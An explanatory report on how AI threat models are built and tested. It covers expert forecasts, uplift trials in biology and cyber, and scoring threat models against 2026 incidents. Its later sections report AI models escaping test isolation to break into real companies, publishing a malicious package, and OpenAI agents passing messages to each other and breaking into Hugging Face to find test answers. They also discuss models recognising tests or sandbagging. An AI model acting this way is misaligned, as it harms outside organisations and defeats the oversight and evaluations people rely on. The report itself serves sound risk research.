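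Group A thought many criminals have limited skills, so an AI model this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware work involves many messy, connected problems that isolated puzzles don't capture. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such puzzles won't settle the disagreement, and recommend experiments that measure how much AI helps people with the task itself. Only five experts gave usable answers, so the percentages mean little, but the exercise did show what the experts disagreed about.

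A full risk model takes much more work. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's models often have tens of parameters, and experts estimate each at five levels of AI capability. A model with 20 parameters therefore needs 100 estimates per round, each with its own range. One complete scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

SaferAI has therefore tried using language models in place of human experts. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, see the appeal but warn that the reasoning could be circular, since AI models would again be estimating the danger from systems like themselves.

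### How small errors compound

Suppose a pathway has five steps. With a 50% chance of success at each step, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. With a 60% chance at each, it is about 8%:

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03 \qquad 0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

An error of ten percentage points per step, much smaller than the gap between SaferAI's two groups, multiplies the result by 2.5. Over ten steps, the same error would multiply the result by about six.

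These errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. But an expert's general outlook may make all their estimates too high or all too low. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022. It reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear war.

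### When one model raises every step

Multiplying the five probabilities also treats the steps as independent. That failed in the ransomware example because some criminals were more skilled than others, and it can also fail because of the AI model. Suppose experts think a new AI model is equally likely to turn out strong or weak as an attacker's assistant. With a strong model, each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, and with a weak one, 20% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, which again gives 3% for the whole pathway. The correct answer is

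$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^5) \approx 0.16$$

The true risk is five times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the model is strong.

Analysts can avoid this mistake by asking for the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*, as SaferAI does. In this example, the right answers would be 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, since each success makes it more likely that the model is strong. Experts may not make this adjustment when they consider the steps one at a time, and someone who answers 50% five times will repeat the mistake.

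Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But to include these links, someone has to guess how strongly each pair of parameters is connected, and five parameters form 10 pairs while ten form 45. Past a certain point, the extra guesses can add more uncertainty than they remove.

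### Forecasts of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

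| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

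The experts' own estimates implied that the risk should then have been about 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that when the institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, the median was still 0.3%. This doesn't prove that the forecasters were inconsistent, because the second panel had a different mix of people. The definition had also changed to include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, but that should have raised the estimate, if anything. Perhaps the test seemed less alarming once an AI model had passed it. Whatever the reason, it is risky to plan around a forecast of how dangerous the world will be if AI reaches some milestone, because forecasters may think differently when it does.

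The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, either with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The table shows the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
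|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, possibly because experts forget how hard a task is for beginners. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the result is not a strong reason to replace virologists with superforecasters, but it shows that knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it.

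After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is defensible, since the trial tested 2025 models and the question was about 2028. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, and SaferAI's pilot shows that people can converge without becoming more accurate.

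These data also give a hint of what performance weighting would achieve. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, slightly below the 0.3% for everyone. Most of the disagreement remained, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

### How other forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

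Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a newer panel that predicted the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026.

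| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 600,000 tonnes | 320,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
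| Length of software task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

Forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores. They overestimated how well the novices would do in the laboratory and how fast green technology would grow, both of which depend on physical work. A threat model needs forecasts of what AI will be able to do and of how much this will help someone in practice. If the pattern holds, experts will expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do, but will overestimate their immediate effects. A handful of cases can't establish that pattern, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

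Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that nothing would change, though taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The rule's success shows that a forecaster's record can mislead, because someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen can have an excellent score until the first catastrophe.

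### Can near-term accuracy vouch for long-term estimates?

Critics of these numbers argue that calibration on near-term questions doesn't carry over to unprecedented events. The tournament supports them, since participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Weighting participants by their record would therefore not have settled the dispute about AI.

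Waiting for results won't soon show which estimate is right either. If the yearly risk of a major epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. A decade without a major epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Neither an attack nor the absence of one could have shown that 50% was wrong.

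Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that this probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test them on it.

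The experts' median might also have been different if other experts had agreed to take part. According to other comments on the announcement, about half of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. And 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

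Defenders of elicitation reply that decisions depend on these probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Two people can both rate a risk "low" when one means 0.01% and the other means 1%. With explicit numbers, reviewers can see which assumption most affects the result, and Righetti has put his model online so that readers can change the inputs. Forecasters can also update their estimates before any global catastrophe, because smaller disasters would test their judgement of AI dangers. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

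The defenders are right that numbers make a threat model easier to criticise, but this doesn't make the numbers accurate. The accuracy needed depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree about the total damage and still agree on which safeguard would prevent the most, much as the ammonia teams agreed more on rankings than on numbers. Showing that the total risk is below an acceptable limit is much harder. Estimates usually cover only some of the possible scenarios, so they are closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

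### Attackers who change their plans

Even a ranking of safeguards can be wrong if attackers respond to them. Suppose 80 of 100 attackers use route A, which works 30% of the time, and the other 20 use route B, which works 20% of the time. On average, 28 attacks succeed. A new safeguard cuts the success rate of route A to 3%.

| | Use route A | Use route B | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 80 | 20 | 28 |
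| After, if nobody changes plan | 80 | 20 | about 6 |
| After, if everyone switches to route B | 0 | 100 | 20 |

An analyst who treats the 80–20 split as fixed will expect the safeguard to prevent almost 22 attacks, when it may prevent only eight. The experts could have estimated every number correctly, but their estimates went out of date because the defender acted on them. Researchers have long debated whether this problem rules out using such probabilities for terrorism, and critics have also raised it about the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment. Righetti reports that many recommend combining simple numerical models with qualitative judgement.

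Defenders adapt too, so a fixed probability can also be too high. Hospitals that suffer many ransomware attacks will presumably spend more on backups. Jackson and colleagues say that risk models could include these reactions, but only with many more parameters and greater uncertainty. The alternative is to keep the models simple and update them often, though people at their workshop doubted that the field had enough resources to do so.

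Experts can still help by describing what attackers would do if a safeguard blocked their preferred route. If several experts name the same alternative, the developer can test a safeguard for it before attackers switch, even if the experts can't agree on how many would.

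## Can experiments test the steps of an AI threat model?

Experiments can test some steps of a pathway, and one large trial showed that experts had overestimated how well novices would do at one of them. But a reassuring result applies only to the people, tasks and AI models in the experiment, and it goes out of date as the models improve.

### Which steps can researchers test?

Each step in a pathway is a separate claim. To carry out a biological attack with AI's help, a novice has to want to do it, get useful answers from an AI model, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Nobody could ethically test a release, but researchers can test the laboratory work with a harmless virus.

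If every step is necessary, a step that reliably fails blocks the whole pathway, whereas success at one step is little evidence that the others would succeed. Testing the step that seems hardest therefore makes sense, but an attacker may find a way round it, for example by stealing a virus from a laboratory, which doesn't require the skill to make one.

Researchers use three kinds of test, which support different conclusions:

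| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Give an AI model a task | The model can do the task | Whether people could use this ability to cause harm |
| Uplift trial | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | The model helps those people with that task | Whether it helps other people, or with the other steps |
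| Laboratory demonstration | Give the model an opportunity to misbehave | The model can behave in the feared way | How often it would do so in ordinary use |

Capability evaluations are the cheapest of the three, and developers can repeat them for every new model. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorts its automated biology tests by threat model, with several for known weapons and one for new ones.

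These tests used to be good at ruling out danger, because an AI model that scores below experts is unlikely to replace them. Leading models now match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combines biology with programming, and one model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. The tests can no longer rule out danger from such models, but high scores don't prove that a novice could do the work. Developers are trying to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of real laboratory work.

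Laboratory demonstrations are most relevant to loss of control. Researchers could test one of Anthropic's eight pathways by giving a model a realistic programming job and an opportunity to plant a backdoor. A single backdoor would disprove the claim that the model never plants them, although results from an artificial scenario might reveal little about ordinary use. If the model planted none in 1,000 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.3%, or 3,000 backdoors in a million similar jobs.

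### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site ran the largest uplift trial in a real laboratory, and most forecasters failed to predict its result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer, or were brief.

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory between June and August 2025.

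Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Most of the single-task success rates below are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

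| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
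| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with AI. Neither that difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group grew the cells successfully, compared with 63% of the internet group (p = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

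### What does the null result rule out?

A null result means that researchers did not detect an effect, but there may still be one. There were only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval, which shows the effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62 as a ratio, and from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better as a difference.

| Possible effect of AI on completing all three tasks | Success rate with AI | Does the trial count against it? |
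|---|---|---|
| It halves success | 3.3% | No |
| It makes no difference | 6.6% | No |
| It doubles success | 13.2% | No, but only just |
| It adds 15 percentage points | 21.6% | Yes |
| It multiplies success by five | 33% | Yes |

The choice of measure affects how reassuring the result looks. The trial is evidence against the 15-point gain in the median forecast (from 12% to 27%), but the ratio between those two figures, 2.25, is within the interval. The ratio is usually the measure required for a threat model, because if the number of attempts stays the same, doubling the success rate doubles the number of successful attacks.

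Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The tasks turned out to be much harder, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that it helps at all at about 86%. This is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance, but it fits the pattern on most of the individual tasks. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI models from mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help.

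Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with only a doubling of the chance, presumably because an attacker also has to complete other steps.

The trial also found that five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three tasks, so a threat model that assumes novices can't do this work without AI is too optimistic. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find or build.

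### Poor hands or poor advice?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better AI advice may not help much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a different explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they studied the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them, a part of the DNA task that people can do entirely on a computer.

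The original analysis recorded that 56 participants in the AI group had requested the correct pieces. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the laboratory bench. But many participants had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12/29) instead of 21% (12/56).

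If all 60 participants who requested materials had received perfect advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes, a rate of 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right DNA may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it shows that part of the obstacle was bad advice, which developers can fix more easily than poor laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

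### Trials that stop at a plan

Trials without laboratory work have produced mixed results, including one very large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

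The AI models in that study were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models don't explain the difference. The tasks explain some of the difference. Most of Zhang and colleagues' question sets asked people to choose from a list of answers, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves what to ask, and some may not have recognised a wrong answer. Even in Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

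*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which people with little training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants wrote plans with or without an AI model, and some revised an earlier plan with the model's help. Experts who didn't know which group had written each plan judged its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

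Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, although the AI-assisted plans sometimes received expert-level ratings for their instructions. A single overall figure could have hidden this difference between weapons. They also cite an earlier RAND exercise in which AI models from 2023 made no significant difference to teams planning biological attacks. With only 15 teams, that exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect.

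Small trials are especially easy to misread. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and concluded from this that neither model gives novices material help. But a small, noisy sample leaves the effect uncertain and isn't evidence that it is zero. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much more either one helps novices than the internet alone does.

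*Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from Anthropic's virology planning trial. People who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, so some of the variation between models may be noise.

### Testing the steps of a cyberattack

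Researchers can test more of the steps in a cyberattack because they can safely attack a copy of a real system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and shows that it is much stronger for some steps than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the step of exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An analyst who extended that trend would have expected this ability later than it arrived.

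It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding flaws. In May 2026, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the project, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the funding by giving an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code.

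To test longer attacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks where a model must complete many steps in order. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations. Mythos Preview completed one of them in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. But according to the journalist Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Attacking such systems is the step that matters most for a catastrophe, since critical infrastructure should be well defended.

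Mythos Preview also solves nearly all of Cybench, the set of puzzles that SaferAI used in its pilot. Once a model scores near the maximum on a test, a risk model based on that test can't distinguish it from a much stronger successor.

### How long does a result last?

A reassuring result about AI can go out of date within months. Four leading AI models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, according to a co-author's article for METR (2026). The trial's results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models avoided some of the errors that had held participants back.

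If a model helps novices today, its successors probably will too, unless developers add safeguards. A developer can therefore rely more safely on an old trial that found a large effect than on one that found none.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR article proposes running large trials about twice a year, with cheaper tests for models released in between. Rodriguez and colleagues' work suggests that researchers could find where bad advice stopped people in the last trial, then use the cheaper tests to check whether each new model still gives that advice.

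This schedule depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can strengthen the safeguards if it runs the model itself, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. For models that anyone can download, the trial would have to come before the release.

### People and routes outside the experiment

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that experience changed how much AI helped participants grow cells, but nearly all of them had very little experience. Their trial provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's second biological threat model, in which a well-funded team with several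 recent PhDs develops a new weapon. Testing that model would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

Testing steps separately can also give a wrong estimate of how many people would complete the whole pathway. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. Multiplying the separate success rates, which assumes the two are unrelated, would have given an estimate of fewer than two people managing both. Five did, so the estimate would have been too low, as in the ransomware example.

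Testing abilities separately can also make an AI model look more dangerous than it is. According to the notes in *Section 2*, Mythos Preview could design DNA sequences that fit together correctly or that evade the screening of DNA orders, but couldn't reliably design sequences that did both. A model could pass a test of each ability and still fail at the step an attacker needs. Hong and colleagues' participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial can't show how many would have completed the whole process.

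Researchers choose which steps to test from the threat model, so planned experiments rarely reveal a pathway that nobody has written down.

### When the model recognises the test

By 2026, leading AI models could often tell when they were being tested, and some wrote in their reasoning that they suspected it. A model that behaves well only when it expects someone to be watching could pass every test and still be dangerous in ordinary use. It could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests of that ability.

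Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 1,000 backdoor tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 100 runs are informative, so if it plants no backdoors in those, the upper limit on the rate in ordinary use rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no limit. Researchers don't know how many tests the model has recognised, so they can't calculate the correct limit.

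Counting how often a model says it thinks it is in a test doesn't reliably show how often it suspects one. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi questions a reported fall in this measure, called "verbalized evaluation awareness". A fall could mean that the tests have become more convincing, or that the model has the same suspicions but writes them down less often.

Researchers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real jobs, with the same files, tools and interruptions. They can also compare how the model behaves in more and less realistic versions of a test. If it behaves worse as the test becomes more realistic, its good results on the artificial versions are not evidence that it is safe. If its behaviour stays the same, it may still have recognised even the most realistic version. Uplift trials are somewhat less likely to be recognised, because weeks of questions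 from a confused novice look much like ordinary use, although a model might still treat questions about viruses differently.

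## Can incidents show whether an AI threat model was right?

Incidents can prove that a threat model left something out, as the omitted doses did for the hospital analyses, but they reveal much less about whether the model is complete or its estimate of a catastrophe is accurate.

### How to score a threat model against later events

The scorers need a dated version of the threat model that nobody can edit afterwards. They list the incidents that happened after that date, then check whether the threat model had described four elements of each one:

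- the actor, meaning who or what caused the harm
- the target
- the steps that led to the harm
- the safeguard that failed

A threat model's description should count as predicting an incident only if somebody could have acted on it in advance. "AI systems may behave in unexpected ways" fits almost any incident, but no engineer could build a safeguard from it.

Scoring the four elements separately is more useful than giving a total. Suppose a threat model had correctly described the actor in nine of ten incidents but the failed safeguard in only two. Its writers know where the danger comes from but trust defences that don't work, and a total would hide this.

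An incident's date can change the score because it determines which version of the policy applies. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, the May 2025 version was in force in January 2026, while an incident in April could fall under any of three versions, depending on the day.

### Break-ins during security tests

In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Anthropic described the first three it discovered in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added the fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

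Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

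Irregular, the firm that built these tests, also worked for Meta and Google. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that one of its models exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). It guessed a password in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google's vice-president of security engineering said Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real.

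For the incidents from April onwards, the most detailed threat model to compare them with is Anthropic's Risk Report from February.

| Element | What happened | Was it in the February report? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An AI model with no human attacker behind it | Yes |
| Target | Organisations with no connection to the test | No; the report defined sabotage as tampering with the organisation that uses the model |
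| Steps | The model finds an open connection, treats real systems as part of the exercise and attacks them | Not among the eight pathways |
| Failed safeguard | The isolation of a test environment built by another firm | Overlooked, by Anthropic's own later account |

The last row relies on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes a company-wide effort, begun in April, to strengthen security. That effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

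One element out of four is a poor score, though the report was about catastrophes, and a malicious package that was online for less than an hour is nowhere near one. That is a fair reason for leaving out the harm but a weaker one for leaving out the route, because a more capable model could do far more damage the same way. Anthropic itself concluded in July that it needed "to change how we model such threats".

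Anthropic anticipated the model's behaviour better in its other documents. Its system cards had already described milder cases of recklessness, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching a computer's running processes for users' login details. But Anthropic had not foreseen or tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

Meta's and Google's 2025 frameworks are harder to score. Their thresholds for cyberattacks identified the general kind of harm but not a target, a series of steps or a safeguard that might fail. Leaving out these details is a weakness, because a framework can't be wrong about details it doesn't give.

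The score also depends on why the incident happened, and Anthropic changed its mind about that within six weeks. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs.

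The change in explanation matters for scoring because, as thezvi noted, Anthropic's August report excludes honest mistakes from its threat model for loss of control. Another break-in like these might have fallen outside that threat model under the July explanation, but it would fall inside under the September one.

### Attackers who use AI agents

AI-enabled attacks are a better test of threat models than the break-ins, because such attacks are more common and developers had written about them in advance, notably in the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 threat model for cyberattacks.

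Later that year, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how the company had detected and stopped Chinese attackers who were using its programming agent, Claude Code, for spying. *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (O'Brien, May 2026) reported that Google had stopped hackers who were using AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw.

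By November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was warning of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

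The forum's description fits the actor and the steps well, but it fits the target less well because Anthropic stopped an espionage operation, while the forum's scenario ends in an attack on infrastructure. The British warning is also mainly about volume, which could grow a lot without any model crossing a developer's threshold.

The failed safeguard is the most awkward element for developers. The spies got past Anthropic's protections, and a developer's framework is meant to prevent that. But many of the attackers in the British warning used cheap open models or bought access from illicit resellers, and a company's safeguards on its newest model don't affect an attacker who uses someone else's model.

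Three months after the espionage report, Anthropic still left cyberattacks out of its February Risk Report. The British agency's assessment partly supports that choice, since attacks that ordinary precautions would stop are unlikely to be catastrophic. A single successful attack on a power grid would make the choice much harder to defend.

A more recent prediction can also be scored. In an August 2026 technical report on a break-in by its own agents, OpenAI warned that human attackers would soon use coordinated groups of fast, persistent agents, and that their attacks would be more sophisticated than the one it had just suffered. The November warning matches this prediction on speed and persistence, but not yet on sophistication.

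### Why years without a catastrophe prove little

The 3/n limit for accidents at a single ammonia store applies to AI catastrophes too. If they happen at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

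Five years without a catastrophe therefore give an upper limit of about 3/5, or 0.6 per year, so the average could still be more than one catastrophe every two years. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100 per year would take about 300 years without one.

Even this is too generous, because the danger from AI probably isn't constant. Suppose it doubles every year as models improve. Last year then counts half as much as this year, and the year before counts a quarter as much. Five years without a catastrophe count as only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 1.94 years at today's level of danger, and the upper limit on today's rate rises to about 1.5 catastrophes a year.

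Years without incidents don't show that a threat model is alarmist, just as a decade without a major epidemic wouldn't settle the dispute over biological risk. And anyone who checks the record for an event that would kill everyone will always find that it hasn't happened, because nobody would survive it to check.

### Near misses

Near misses, like the precursors that nuclear regulators study, can reveal a pathway before it does serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a security test. OpenAI's report shows that, in the previous two months, the agents had already attempted or completed most of the steps in the break-in. They worked through an internal server that supplied them with software.

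| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | One agent, given an impossible task, tried and failed to reach the internet through the server | – |
| May 26 | Agents succeeded, partly by leaving messages for each other on the server | A team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| June 27 | Agents scanned the internal network and set off an alarm | Staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
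| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the server and overloaded it | Staff took it offline, blocked the flaw and resumed security tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents began to get out through a different flaw | Staff detected suspicious activity on July 19 |

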